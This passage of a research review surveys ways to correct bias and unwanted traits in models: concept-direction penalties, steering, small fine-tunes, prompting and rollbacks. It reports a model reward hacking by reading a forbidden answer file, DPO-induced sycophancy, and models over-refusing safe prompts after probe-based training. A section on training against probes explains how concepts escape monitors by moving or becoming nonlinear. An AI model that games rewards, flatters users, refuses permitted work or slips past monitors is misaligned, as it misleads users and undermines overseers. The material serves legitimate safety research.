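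They then trained the whole network. Penalties at the final layer gave the 93–97.7% accuracy mentioned earlier. At layer 9, accuracy ranged from 85.9% with Gradient × Input to 93.8% with Shuffle, and the penalties did better than the erasure methods. So the choice of penalty matters more when the representation can change.

The choice of direction matters even with a frozen network. In one comparison, penalising reliance along the difference of means gave a worst-group accuracy of about 90%, compared with about 80% for a logistic probe's direction and 61–63% for a least-squares probe's. In the toy screener, making the readout ignore the probe's direction, (0.3, 1.6), would leave a reliance of 0.39 on *u*, so the screener would still score the average résumé 0.79 higher under a man's name.

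A penalty can also apply only in certain circumstances. In another experiment, Fel and colleagues trained a golf-ball classifier to rely on the tee when one was visible and otherwise on the ball. They used a sparse autoencoder's features to detect the tee, so nobody had to mark it in the pictures. When a tee was present, covering it lowered the classifier's score for "golf ball" by about 27%, while covering the ball lowered it by about 7%. An employer could in principle use the same technique to make a screener ignore gender except where a legitimate rule requires considering it.

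The chest X-ray experiment is closer to real use. The task was to detect a collapsed lung. In the training set of 1,152 X-rays, every patient with a collapsed lung had a chest drain and nobody else did. Ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 33.3%. Training on data balanced between patients with and without drains raised it to 56.0%.

To find the shortcut automatically, Fel and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 12,288 features on the image model's activations. They picked the 120 features that best separated X-rays with and without a collapsed lung. They then had a language model rate how likely each feature was to be a misleading cue, based on the X-rays where the feature was strongest. They used two versions of the prompt. One mentioned drains, and the other referred only to cues that weren't evidence of the disease. With the second version, the language model also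 identified electrode leads, text printed on the image and the image's borders.

The researchers scored 600 other X-rays by the suspicious features, paired high-scoring ones with low-scoring ones, and estimated up to eight directions from the differences. Penalising the model's reliance on these directions matched, and in several cases exceeded, the 56.0% achieved with balanced data. Eight directions worked better than one, perhaps because drains vary in position or because several cues were misleading.

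These gains are uncertain because each group in the test set had only 25 patients, and one patient changes a group's accuracy by 4 points. The search also relied on knowing about the drains. The researchers had selected the 600 X-rays to be balanced by drain, and they chose the penalty's settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with drain labels. A hospital that didn't suspect drains would have neither the balanced X-rays nor the labels. A worst-group accuracy around 56% is also far too low for clinical use, even if it compares well with balanced training.

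### Preference data that teach unwanted traits

A developer who knew which examples taught a trait could remove them before training. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) uses sparse autoencoders to look for such examples in preference data, where each prompt comes with a chosen and a rejected answer. The main experiments use the language model Llama-3.1-8B and Dolci, a public dataset.

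They first group features that tend to be active together, such as those for refusals. Separately, they group pairs of answers on similar subjects. For each pair of answers, a score *d* is positive if a group of features appears more in the chosen answer than in the rejected one. They then calculate

Δ = average *d* inside a subject group − average *d* outside it.

A large positive Δ suggests that training on this subject will make the model show those features more often. Subtracting the average outside the group removes differences found across the dataset, such as chosen answers being longer.

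Bhalla and colleagues checked the predictions by training the model with DPO and comparing its answers before and after. The predicted changes in features explained 90% of the variation in the actual changes (*R*² = 0.9). A version of the method that started from types of prompt was less accurate (*R*² = 0.58). Many of its prompt groups made up only about 0.1% of the data, so they had little effect on the trained model.

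The audit found examples that rewarded complying with unsafe requests and others that rewarded going along with users' speculative physics. After DPO, the model did become less safe and more sycophantic about physics. So the method can reveal a problem that a developer would probably miss by reading only a sample of the data.

Correcting the problem was harder. Bhalla and colleagues tried removing examples, subtracting a feature's score from the reward, steering during training, and adding a prompt that asked for the unwanted trait so that the model wouldn't learn it as a general habit. Correcting the reward was the most reliable way to restore refusals of harmful requests in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They also tried to prevent four narrower behaviours, including sycophancy about physics and inventing web links. The best method reduced each on average, but the reduction was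 statistically clear only for invented links.

General sycophancy barely changed. The model was already highly sycophantic before DPO, and strengthening the correction only returned it to roughly that level. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that models learn most of their sycophancy before preference training. Removing obvious examples of an unwanted behavior may not be enough either. When Bhalla and colleagues filtered out examples of questionable fan fiction, DPO still made the model somewhat more likely to write it, possibly because it learned from related examples.

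Fel and colleagues studied a case in which the preference data hardly show the trait. Blank and colleagues (2026) had found that DPO made OLMo 3, an open language model, more sycophantic. A language model judge labelled less than 1% of the answers sycophantic, and more of those were rejected than chosen. Most of the chosen answers came from Qwen3-32B, and the rejected ones from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The larger model is over ten times as sycophantic, so OLMo may have picked up the trait from the general difference between the two.

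In the sycophancy test, the model answers a factual multiple-choice question and the user then insists that the answer is wrong. The sycophancy rate is the share of answers the model changes. Fel and colleagues used the model from before DPO to estimate a direction from replies in which it changed its answer and replies in which it kept it. Steering along this direction could move the rate anywhere from 0% to 90%, which is strong evidence that the direction affects sycophancy.

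During DPO, they penalised reliance on this direction in the preference margin, which measures how much more the model favours the chosen answer than the rejected one. With the Gradient × Input penalty, the 7-billion-parameter model stayed about as sycophantic as before DPO, while its average score on six benchmarks rose as much as with ordinary DPO. The method also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters, and needed only a small search over values of *λ* between 0.1 and 1.

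The alternatives did worse. Removing 30,000 of roughly 125,000 pairs reduced sycophancy only slightly. Filtering, correcting the reward and asking for sycophancy in the training prompt all reduced sycophancy but also lost some of DPO's benefits, much as lowering the learning rate did. Preventative steering had moderate results. The Shuffle and Noise penalties failed, even though Shuffle had been the best penalty at layer 9 on Waterbirds.

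The correction was concentrated in a few layers. The researchers copied the weights of five consecutive layers, just below where they applied the penalty, into the model trained with ordinary DPO. That model then gained about three-quarters of the reduction in sycophancy, and its benchmark average changed by at most 0.6 points.

This is the best evidence here that a penalty can succeed where cleaning the data fails, but the penalty was meant only to stop DPO from adding sycophancy, and it did not remove what the model had already learned. The test also covers only whether the model gives up an answer under pressure, not flattering advice or agreement with a user's opinion.

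### Reward hacking and harmful answers

Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way the developer didn't intend. Fel and colleagues trained the language model Qwen3.5-9B on an arithmetic game in which the target number was in a file the model had been told not to read. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the share of attempts that opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. Subtracting a probe's score from the reward almost eliminated these attempts, and the model solved 96–98% of the puzzles honestly. Discarding the attempts that opened the file worked in only one of three runs.

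The correction carried over to chess puzzles with a forbidden solution file, although the model had no further training on them. The corrected model opened the file in at most 0.4% of attempts, compared with 99% after ordinary training on the arithmetic game and 30% before any training on the game.

In a related experiment on harmful requests, the reward came entirely from a concept direction in a frozen copy of the original model. A standard harmfulness score fell from about 0.7 to 0.01 in two language models, but the models also refused 14–20% of safe prompts. After much longer training, their replies to harmful prompts became repetitive moralising, and they answered only 40% and 58% of the safe prompts. The probe could still detect harmful content well, so a developer who monitored only the probe would have missed the damage.

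### How a concept escapes the penalty

Even with a penalty on one direction, training still rewards using the concept. In the Waterbirds training data, the background still predicts the label perfectly, so the total loss falls if background information can reach the readout by an unpenalized route. When the layers below the penalty or projection were also trained, Fel and colleagues observed the concept moving to a new direction, disappearing from the layer, or surviving in nonlinear form.

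The toy screener shows how the concept can move. Suppose its labels come from past decisions that favoured men, and a penalty holds the readout at (0.4, −0.3). Training can change the earlier layer so that men's names also shift an activation along the experience direction, (0.8, −0.6), which the readout still uses. Each unit of this shift adds 0.5 to the score, so a shift of 4 would restore the original gap of 2.0 while leaving the reliance along *u* at zero.

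Fel and colleagues derive how quickly this happens in a simple two-layer linear model after a projection removes the concept. If *W*ₓ holds the first layer's weights for the concept, they change at the rate

d*W*ₓ/d*t* = −(*Pw*) × average(*δx*).

Here *x* is the concept's value, *δ* is the prediction error on each example, and *Pw* is the part of the readout that the projection leaves intact. Removing a useful concept makes the errors correlate with it, so the average is not zero. The existing value of *W*ₓ doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so re-encoding starts at the first training step even if the projection has removed the concept completely. The re-encoding also happens along *Pw*, the direction the readout uses for legitimate features.

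The same thing happened on Waterbirds. When the penalty stayed on the original direction, the background's actual direction drifted away from it. Direction refresh corrects this by re-estimating the direction during training and moving the penalty to the new estimate. The main experiments did this every 100 steps. In a separate test, refreshing every 50 steps raised worst-group accuracy from about 85% to 95% and kept it there. With 5,000 steps between refreshes, the model's reliance on the background grew back after each refresh. The right interval depends on the learning rate and on how much the concept helps with the task.

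Refreshing an erasure can also remove useful information, because the model may have re-encoded the concept along the same direction as that information. If gender has moved onto the toy screener's experience direction, erasing that direction also removes experience. In a simulated network, erasing again soon after re-encoding reduced accuracy to about 50%, although the network could have reached 65% without the concept.

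Some penalties can erase the concept entirely. Gradient × Input multiplies the readout's sensitivity to the concept by the activation's position along the concept's direction, so training can reduce the penalty by making either one zero. When Fel and colleagues applied it at the final layer, pictures of the same kind of bird on land and on water ended up in the same place in activation space, and even a new nonlinear probe could not tell the backgrounds apart. Erasing the concept is harmless only if the model doesn't need it for anything else. Blocking the gradient through the position makes training change the readout instead, so the concept stays readable.

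When the researchers applied LEACE at layer 9 and kept training the whole network, the network still encoded the background, but nonlinearly. The original background probe's AUROC fell to 0.44 and a newly trained linear probe reached only 0.59, both close to chance, but a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. Two layers later, linear probes could detect the background again.

LEACE equalises the groups' averages, but it doesn't remove information carried by combinations of features. Suppose another number in the screener's layer is +1 for men with above-average experience and women with below-average experience, and −1 for everyone else. If men and women are equally experienced, this number averages zero for both, so LEACE leaves it unchanged. A later layer can multiply it by +1 for applicants with above-average experience and by −1 for the others, which gives +1 for every man and −1 for every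 woman. Fel and colleagues show that ordinary layers contain approximate products like this even before training. Training under repeated erasure strengthens these products, and later layers learn to use them.

They demonstrated this in another simulated network, re-estimating the erased direction every 20 steps. The network's best possible accuracy was 79.2% with the concept and 60.8% without it. At first, each new erasure reduced accuracy to about 60.8%. After 600 to 800 steps, accuracy stayed close to 79% even immediately after an erasure, so the network was using the concept in a form that linear erasure could not remove. In a single run of a similar simulation, the network instead learned a new linear encoding when the direction was re-estimated every 20 steps, and came to rely on a nonlinear one only at intervals of 10 steps or fewer. The simulations therefore don't establish a safe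 interval for real models.

The reliance penalties did not cause this problem at layer 9 of the Waterbirds model, where the original probe kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 under all of them. This is a good reason to prefer a penalty to repeated erasure when training the whole network, although a different task or a longer run could give a different result.

### Training on a probe and monitoring with it

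Developers also use probes to monitor models for unwanted behaviour. Training against a probe may make it unreliable for monitoring, because the model could learn to avoid triggering the probe while behaving as before. Zvi Mowshowitz and others have argued that developers should avoid such training for this reason. Fel and colleagues define five levels of monitoring to find out what remains detectable, each allowing more of the original probe to change than the last.

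| Level | Monitor | What success at this level means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The original probe, unchanged | The existing monitor still works |
| 2 | A new linear probe at the same layer | The concept may have moved, but is still linear |
| 3 | A new nonlinear probe at the same layer | The layer still contains the concept in some form |
| 4 | A probe at another layer | The concept is readable elsewhere in the model |
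| 5 | A separate model that reads the inputs or outputs | The behaviour is detectable from outside |

The next table shows how well linear probes performed in the main experiments. The scores are AUROC, except for reward hacking, which uses accuracy averaged over the two classes. A dash marks a missing score.

| Training | Original probe before | Original probe after | New linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
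| Sycophancy, Gradient × Input penalty | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Reward hacking, score used only as a reward | 0.98 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Reward hacking, gradients through the probe | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Harmful answers, score used only as a reward | 0.87 | 0.84–0.86 | – |
| Harmful answers, gradients through the probe | 0.87 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 |
| Waterbirds, LEACE at layer 9 | – | 0.44 | 0.59 |

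If developers use the probe's score only as a reward, training changes which answers the model tends to give. If they also let gradients pass through the probe, training can directly change the activations that the probe reads, and the original probe deteriorates much more. In the experiment on harmful answers, 400 updates of this kind of training reduced the original probe's AUROC on one model, Mistral-7B, to 0.30, meaning it usually rated harmful answers as safer than safe ones. New linear probes still scored between 0.83 and 0.87.

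Fel and colleagues agree with the critics about the danger, but argue for careful measurement instead of a ban. In their experiments, a new linear probe could still detect a concept that had moved, and a nonlinear probe could detect one that had become nonlinear. They also point out that ordinary training can make models harder to monitor, for example when developers adjust rewards in response to the cheating they happen to notice.

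The results support part of this reply, showing that training on a representation doesn't always ruin a monitor and that some methods are much safer than others. But a new probe needs fresh labelled examples, and a developer has to suspect that the old one has failed before training a replacement. The researchers also acknowledge that a concept may go undetected in other ways, such as by spreading across layers or tokens, and that nobody knows whether the results hold for the largest models and training runs.

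The danger is smaller for a bias that developers can measure from the model's outputs. A name-swap audit compares the screener's decisions rather than its activations, so it can expose a gender gap that the original probe no longer detects. Developers have no equally simple check for a model that behaves well only when it appears to be under test, so they have much more reason to keep a probe out of training in that case.

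## Time saved against retraining and feedback

Estimating a concept direction takes one pass over a few hundred examples, so it is usually much quicker than retraining a model. But developers still have to notice the bias, decide what the model should do instead, gather examples, test the corrected model and release it.

| Stage | In the case of the toy screener | Does changing the representation shorten it? |
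|---|---|---|
| Detecting the bias | An audit or a complaint shows that names affect interviews | No |
| Specifying it | The employer decides what gender may and may not affect | No |
| Collecting examples | Developers gather résumés that reveal the bias or break it | Often, because swapped names need no correct labels |
| Computing the fix | Developers retrain the model, or estimate a direction and edit it | Yes, and this is usually the largest saving |
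| Validating it | Developers repeat the audit and check the model's other abilities | No, and choosing a layer and strength can add tests |
| Releasing it | The new weights or the added code go into service | Only if the serving software already supports such edits |

Suppose, for illustration, that correcting the screener takes 30 days: 5 to detect the bias, 3 to specify it, 5 to collect examples, 10 to retrain, 5 to validate and 2 to release. If an edit that takes an hour replaces the retraining, the correction takes just over 20 days, which is about 1.5 times as fast. An instant edit would save only one more hour, because the other stages still take 20 days.

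The saving grows if the first attempt fails. With three rounds of computing and validating, the retraining route takes 60 days and the direct route about 30. If the direct route also needed fewer examples, so that collecting them took one day instead of five, a single attempt would take about 16 days.

Validating a fix can take more computing than making it. To measure the remaining gap to within half a percentage point, the screener's developers would need about 15,000 pairs of résumés, or 30,000 requests. *Debias It Yourself* (Raj, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) timed Llama-3.1-8B at 2.72 seconds per request on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor, with requests running one at a time. At that speed the audit would take about 23 hours. With the larger Llama-3.3-70B, at 7.22 seconds per request, it would take two and a half days. Developers can shorten the audit by running many requests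 at once, whichever method they used to correct the model.

### Small fine-tunes

Retraining can also be fast. Raj and colleagues adapted five exercises that psychologists use to reduce prejudice in people. In one, a person who notices a stereotype looks for facts about the individual instead of the group. The researchers wrote each exercise as three steps, then had Llama-3.3-70B generate biased statements and apply the steps to them. This produced 67,500 candidate training pairs. Each fine-tuning run used only 500 of these pairs, plus 100 general examples, and trained a small set of added weights for 90 training steps.

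By itself, the fine-tune did little. The researchers tested three models on five bias benchmarks, one of which has two parts, which gives 18 comparisons with the uncorrected models. Training clearly reduced bias in two of these and clearly increased it in one, while the other 15 differences were too small to rule out chance. (The paper's raw scores show a larger gain for the smallest model on BBQ's ambiguous questions than this analysis does.)

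Asking the model to revise its answer worked much better than training it. The model answers as usual, then gets its answer back with the instructions for one exercise and writes a new answer. Without any training, revision clearly reduced bias in 13 of the 18 comparisons and increased it in one. On WinoBias, a benchmark that tests whether a model links pronouns to jobs by stereotype, Llama-3.1-8B's gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences was 27.7 points at the start, 26.1 after training, 12.0 with revision and 9.0 with both.

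Revision takes effect at once but doubles the response time on Llama-3.1-8B, from 2.72 to 5.47 seconds, which adds 0.76 processor-hours per thousand requests. Over 400,000 requests, that would be about 300 processor-hours, comparable to the "few hundred" that Raj and colleagues report for all their data generation, training and testing. A busy service might therefore prefer a correction that takes longer to prepare but adds no computing time to each request.

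When Llama-3.1-8B freely completed sentences about people, the combination of training and revision reduced the average harm score from 0.96 to 0.10 out of 6, but the model refused or deflected almost every time. This weakness does not show up in the main benchmarks.

The same paper is one of the few to compare a small fine-tune with activation steering. Raj and colleagues ran FairSteer, the conditional steering method of Li and colleagues, on all three models. On Llama-3.1-8B, it barely changed the CrowS-Pairs score and raised the bias score on ambiguous BBQ questions from 7.4 to 22.8 (zero is ideal), although Li and colleagues had found large gains in BBQ accuracy on similar models. Two unrelated methods also scored between 22 and 25 in the new test, so part of the increase may come from how Raj and colleagues ran the methods rather than from steering. Siddique and colleagues found that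 steering beat fine-tuning on BBQ, but their comparison is also inconclusive because their fine-tuned model had lost most of its general ability.

Other training methods need much more data. *Self-Debias* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used 20,000 annotated samples to teach a model to correct biased reasoning as it writes. Training began with supervised fine-tuning on unbiased reasoning and on corrections of biased reasoning. Next came preference training that compares two lines of reasoning only from the point where the bias enters, and then training on the model's own successful corrections. The finished model averaged 81.7 over six fairness tests and two reasoning tests, compared with 77.5 for Qwen3-8B, the best existing model in the comparison. Most of that lead came from the supervised stage, the simplest of the three, which reached 80.6 on its own.

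Researchers have had a quick way to retrain image classifiers for years. In 2022, Polina Kirichenko, Pavel Izmailov and Andrew Gordon Wilson showed that a classifier that relies on the background often still encodes the object well. They retrained only the last layer, using data in which the background did not predict the label. This matched or beat the best methods of the time on standard benchmarks. For large models trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, the retraining took only minutes on one graphics processor.

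For the toy screener, last-layer retraining would mean refitting two weights on fair decisions about a balanced set of applicants. Subtracting the gender component from the weights would save little, if any, time. The direct method has the advantage when balanced, labelled examples are hard to find, as in the fully confounded version of Waterbirds.

*Persona features control emergent misalignment* (2025), by researchers at OpenAI, reports another quick repair. Models fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples had begun to give harmful answers, and further fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored normal behaviour. A bias that a model picked up throughout its training may be harder to remove this way than a fault from a recent, narrow fine-tune.

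The table sets these figures beside those for direct corrections.

| Correction | Examples | Reported training effort |
|---|---|---|
| Background direction (Fel and colleagues) | 64 birds, each on two backgrounds | – |
| Steering vectors (Siddique and colleagues) | 300 pairs of prompts for each kind of bias | None |
| Conditional steering (Li and colleagues) | 110 pairs for the vector, labelled answers for the detector and 2,200 questions for choosing a layer | – |
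| Removing attention heads (Islam and colleagues) | 500 paragraphs and 100 questions | About 5 minutes on one processor to train the artificial token |
| Last-layer retraining (Kirichenko and colleagues) | A labelled set in which the cue does not predict the answer | Minutes on one processor for large image models |
| Small fine-tune (Raj and colleagues) | 500 examples of debiasing and 100 general ones | 90 steps |
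| Repair of a harmful fine-tune (OpenAI) | A few hundred | A short fine-tune |
| Training in self-correction (Feng and colleagues) | 20,000 annotated samples | Three stages of training |

The figures from these studies support the claim that computing a fix can take minutes or hours instead of days, for small fine-tunes as well as direct edits. The two methods also need similar numbers of examples. But none of the studies timed a whole correction, from the first sign of bias to the release of a corrected model. Their figures also leave out earlier work, such as generating the 67,500 candidate pairs or finding which layer to edit.

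A dataset prepared for one bias may also help with others. When Raj and colleagues trained a model only on gender examples, its bias on other subjects fell by up to 14.8%. Xu and colleagues found that DPO on gender examples alone did about as well as DPO on examples of every kind of bias in their data. A developer who already has such a dataset could collect much less data when correcting another bias.

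### How well prompting competes

Prompting requires no training, so it is the fastest correction to try. BiasFreeBench, a benchmark by Xu and colleagues, compares four ways of prompting with four ways of training. The prompts warn the model about bias, ask it to reconsider its answer, have it rewrite the question first, or tell it to reason step by step while avoiding bias. Two of the training methods are DPO and supervised fine-tuning on unbiased answers. A third, Safe RLHF, trains separate models of helpfulness and harm. The fourth, called a task vector, trains a copy of the model to give biased answers and subtracts the resulting change from the original weights.

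The table gives the percentage of unbiased answers, averaged over the methods of each type that the researchers ran on a model. BBQ has short questions, and FairMT-Bench has five-turn conversations.

| Model | BBQ: no correction | BBQ: prompting | BBQ: training | FairMT: no correction | FairMT: prompting | FairMT: training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4 | 78.4 | 59.9 | 76.8 | 86.4 | 83.5 |
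| Mistral-7B | 81.2 | 91.8 | 76.1 | 73.3 | 91.5 | 71.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.3 | 68.3 | 47.8 | 58.8 | 85.1 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 53.9 | 72.8 | 61.5 | 66.6 | 86.3 | 67.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 46.8 | 76.6 | 49.0 | 77.8 | 89.8 | 72.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.3 | 80.8 | 44.5 | 79.9 | 93.5 | 83.1 |

Prompting had the higher average in all twelve comparisons. In tests on five sizes of Qwen2.5, prompting worked better on larger models, while the effect of training stayed about the same. But the results depended heavily on the prompt. On Llama-3.1-8B, a warning about bias raised the FairMT score from 76.8% to 89.2% but left the BBQ score at about 52%. Rewriting the question raised the BBQ score but not the FairMT score.

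The comparison put the training methods at some disadvantage, so their averages don't show what a well-designed fine-tune could do. Three of the four were trained on StereoSet's short sentence pairs, which look quite different from the test questions. Safe RLHF lowered the BBQ score of every model it was applied to, possibly because it made the models more likely to pick a definite answer when the right answer was that nobody could tell. The task vector had the best BBQ score of the training methods on all but one model, but it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 23 points on a reading test and 34 on a test of everyday reasoning. None of the eight methods edits activations, so the benchmark can't show whether prompting is better than steering.

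Feng and colleagues got much worse results from prompting. When they asked four existing models to reconsider their answers, the models' average scores fell by between 6.5 and 13.5 points. Qwen2.5-7B dropped from 90.6 to 63.7 on BBQ, although a similar prompt had improved the same model in BiasFreeBench. The two studies used different prompts and scoring. BiasFreeBench used only ambiguous questions and accepted any answer that was not stereotyped, which favours prompts that make a model more cautious. A prompt that scores well there could still make a model worse at questions with a definite answer.

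A related experiment by Feng and colleagues suggests why a model may fail to correct itself. They forced models to begin their reasoning with a biased step, such as the claim that a chief executive needs to be dominant. The models wrote a word such as "wait" or "but" in 12–33% of cases, yet usually still reached the biased conclusion. Adding an instruction to review the finished answer lowered accuracy further.

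The hiring audit by Karvonen and Marks is the clearest case of direct correction working better than instructions. Large race gaps appeared even though every prompt included an anti-bias statement, and editing the model's activations almost removed them. Developers could have spent days rewording those instructions without success, so a prompt saves time only if it works in the situation where people will use the model.

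### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI fixed its sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 quickly once it recognised the problem. By the company's account, the release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI then monitored early use and user feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was behaving badly. The company changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday 28 April it began a rollback, which took a day so that the service would stay stable.

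A steering vector would have saved little time here. OpenAI already had a replacement model, so there was nothing to compute, and it spent most of the five days noticing the problem and switching versions. Detecting the problem before the launch could have saved all five days. Some expert testers had felt by then that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy, and the results of its other tests looked good.

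Rolling back to an earlier version removes a bias only if that version lacks it, so it can't correct a screener that has always favoured men. The previous GPT-4o was less sycophantic than the update, but it may still have been somewhat sycophantic. Rolling back also discards whatever else the update improved.

### Stereotypes that form during use

Feedback can also create a bias. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had language models play a hiring consultant in a fictional city. In each of 40 rounds, the model chose one of four applicants for a job, drawn from four invented groups: the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. It was then told whether the hire had succeeded, and earned a point if so. Applicants from every group had the same 90% chance of success in every job.

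Even so, the models began to give different kinds of job to different groups. The researchers divided the jobs into four classes, one with doctors and teachers, for example, and another with janitors and cashiers. They measured the separation with a stratification index:

index = 2 − average entropy of the groups' jobs.

A group's entropy is 2 bits if its members' jobs are spread evenly over the four classes and 0 if they are all in one class, so the index runs from 0 to 2. Random hiring scores about 0.25 rather than 0, because an even spread is unlikely with so few hires. Human players scored 0.84. The leading models averaged 1.39, and OpenAI's o3 reached 1.83. Newer and larger models generally scored higher.

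The jobs each group got varied widely from run to run, so the models mostly formed these biases from early results during the game rather than in training. If a Tufa doctor did well, a model tended to choose another Tufa for similar jobs, so it learned little about how the other groups would do.

Wu and colleagues did not tell the models that their earlier decisions had been unfair. Instead, they changed the opening instructions. They asked the model to be fair, described the city as one that values diversity, or described the model itself as valuing equality. These changes sometimes helped, but none worked nearly as well as a bonus for variety. Under this rule, a hire earned an extra

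1 / (1 + *n*)

points, where *n* is the number of people from the same group whom the model had already hired for that class of job.

Unlike a request to be fair, the bonus changes which choices earn the most points. Over ten openings in one class, hiring from a single group earns 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10, or about 2.9 extra points, while rotating among the four groups earns about 6.7. With the bonus, Gemini remained biased, but almost all the other models spread the groups more evenly than random hiring would.

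Better information about applicants also reduced the index. In a version about settling refugees in Canadian cities, adding each person's age and education reduced it by 0.70 on average, compared with 0.42 for adding hair colour and the shape of a tattoo.

For a bias like this, changing the instructions is faster than changing the representation. The model forms its preference during the game and may prefer Tufa doctors in one game and Weki doctors in the next, so developers can't estimate the preference's direction in advance. They might try to remove the model's information about group membership in general, but Wu and colleagues did not test that. However, the bonus can reduce the number of successful hires if the groups' success rates really differ, for instance because of education.

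### When direct correction is faster

Direct correction probably saves the most time when a bias survives prompting, the developers have the weights, and the alternative is a long training run or a new round of human judgements. The hiring models that Karvonen and Marks tested fit this description well. Direct correction also saves time when developers expect to make several attempts, because they can change the strength of an edit without retraining. A company that already has tested directions and software that supports edits could correct the same bias sooner next time, although a new model would still need its own tests.

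If a few hundred suitable examples already exist, a small fine-tune or last-layer retraining may be as quick as editing the model's representations, and neither requires extra code to run with every request. But a fine-tune can finish quickly and change very little, as the results of Raj and colleagues show. If a recent update introduced the bias, restoring the previous version is usually at least as fast as an edit.

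Developers can use more than one route. OpenAI used both a new prompt and a rollback. An employer that finds a gender gap in its screener can stop using it the same day and have people read the résumés, so applicants don't have to wait for the slower stages of the correction.

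## Side effects on other behaviour and other groups

A correction can pass the name-swap audit and still make the screener worse in several ways, and a test for one will usually miss the others. The screener may judge experience less accurately (a loss of capability) or write stranger summaries (a change in unrelated behaviour). It may also start marking down older applicants (harm to another group) or swing from favouring men to favouring women (overcorrection).

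### Why an edit affects more than its target

A layer usually represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts' directions can't all be at right angles to each other. Moving an activation along one direction therefore also moves it along others. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) gives such shared subspaces as a reason steering one category of behaviour changes others.

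In the toy screener's earlier layer, where the score weights are (1, 0.5), suppose that being over 50 shifts an applicant's activation by (−0.3, 0.6). The two changes cancel (−0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0), so age doesn't affect the score. Removing the reliance on gender changes the weights to (0.4, −0.3), so the same shift now lowers the score by 0.3. The gender correction has created an age bias, which an audit that only swaps men's and women's names can't detect.

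A direction can also include attributes that happen to correlate with the concept. Without matched pairs, the developers' difference of means was (2, 1), a mixture of gender and experience. The score weights (1, 0.5) point in the same direction, so projecting it out would remove the gender gap only by giving every applicant the same score. Real layers have far more than two numbers, so the damage would normally be partial and harder to notice.

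A large shift can also push activations outside the range that later layers learned from. Projection to zero may have done this to the Gemma-3 models, and even affine editing lowered their MMLU scores. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes tests in which stronger steering at late layers kept making a concept more prominent in the answers, while at earlier layers the concept became more prominent and then less, so results at a single strength can mislead.

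### Changing one bias and moving another

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early attempt to measure these effects on social bias. The company's researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet with each of 29 sparse autoencoder features, most of them related to social bias or politics, at strengths from −20 to 20. The model's accuracy on general knowledge stayed fairly stable for all 29 features between −5 and 5, but fell sharply outside that range.

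Changing a feature's strength affected other biases even within the safe range. One feature, labelled "gender bias awareness", was active on text that discussed gender bias. Raising its strength from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score on BBQ by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration itself changed them by 3.9%. The text that activates a feature evidently does not reliably predict what strengthening it will do.

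Strengthening either of two features, "neutrality and impartiality" or "multiple perspectives and balance", worked better and tended to lower the bias scores in all nine BBQ categories. At a strength of 5, the second feature reduced age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7% without reducing accuracy on BBQ, although the overall bias score fell by only about 3%. These estimates are noisy because the researchers sampled ten answers per question. In a small comparison on the political questions, prompts had side effects similar to steering.

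A side effect can also make a correction look successful. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, a 2025 workshop paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning, tests steering meant to reduce stereotypes in pretrained and fine-tuned models. In pretrained models, steering suppressed stereotypical outputs. In fine-tuned models, it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs, but this difference was not visible in the aggregate scores.

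A bias score can improve even if the model produces a stereotype as often as before. Suppose the score is the stereotype's share of relevant completions, with an ideal of 50%, and a model completes sentences with the stereotype 50% of the time, its opposite 30% of the time and something unrelated 20% of the time. If steering cuts the unrelated completions to 5% and the opposite rises to 45%, the score falls from 62.5% to 52.6%, although the model still produces the stereotype 50% of the time.

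The paper's tentative explanation is that fine-tuning concentrates activations in fewer directions, so unrelated behaviours overlap more. If the finding holds widely, it matters a great deal, because nearly all models people use have been fine-tuned.

### Steering compared with prompting

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) made a much broader comparison, testing 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Each method had to make a model express a given concept while answering ordinary instructions. The test covered 500 concepts, with 72 pairs of example answers for each. A language model rated how clearly each answer expressed the concept, from 0 to 2.

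The researchers tracked eleven possible side effects:

- **Language quality:** fluency.
- **Task capabilities:** language understanding, general knowledge, mathematics, relevance of the answer to the instruction, and compliance with precise instructions.
- **Safety and reliability:** success of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), refusals of harmless requests, truthfulness, and bias on two kinds of BBQ question, those with and without enough information to answer.

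For each measure, they calculated how much worse the steered model did than the original, put the declines on a common scale and averaged them. They repeated this at several strengths for methods with a strength setting. Side effects generally grew with the intended effect.

No activation method expressed the concepts more strongly than the main prompting method without also causing larger average side effects. The prompting method used a short instruction for each concept, written by a language model. One of the strongest activation methods, A-PSR, learns a direction and a rule for how strongly to apply it at each token. On the larger model, it raised the expression score by 1.30 points, with an average normalised loss of 0.12.

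The next table shows results for the smaller model, with each method tested at a single strength. Relevance and fluency are also scored from 0 to 2. Arrows separate results for English prompts (left) from results for prompts in four other languages (right).

| Method | Gain in expression (English) | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 → 0.20 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
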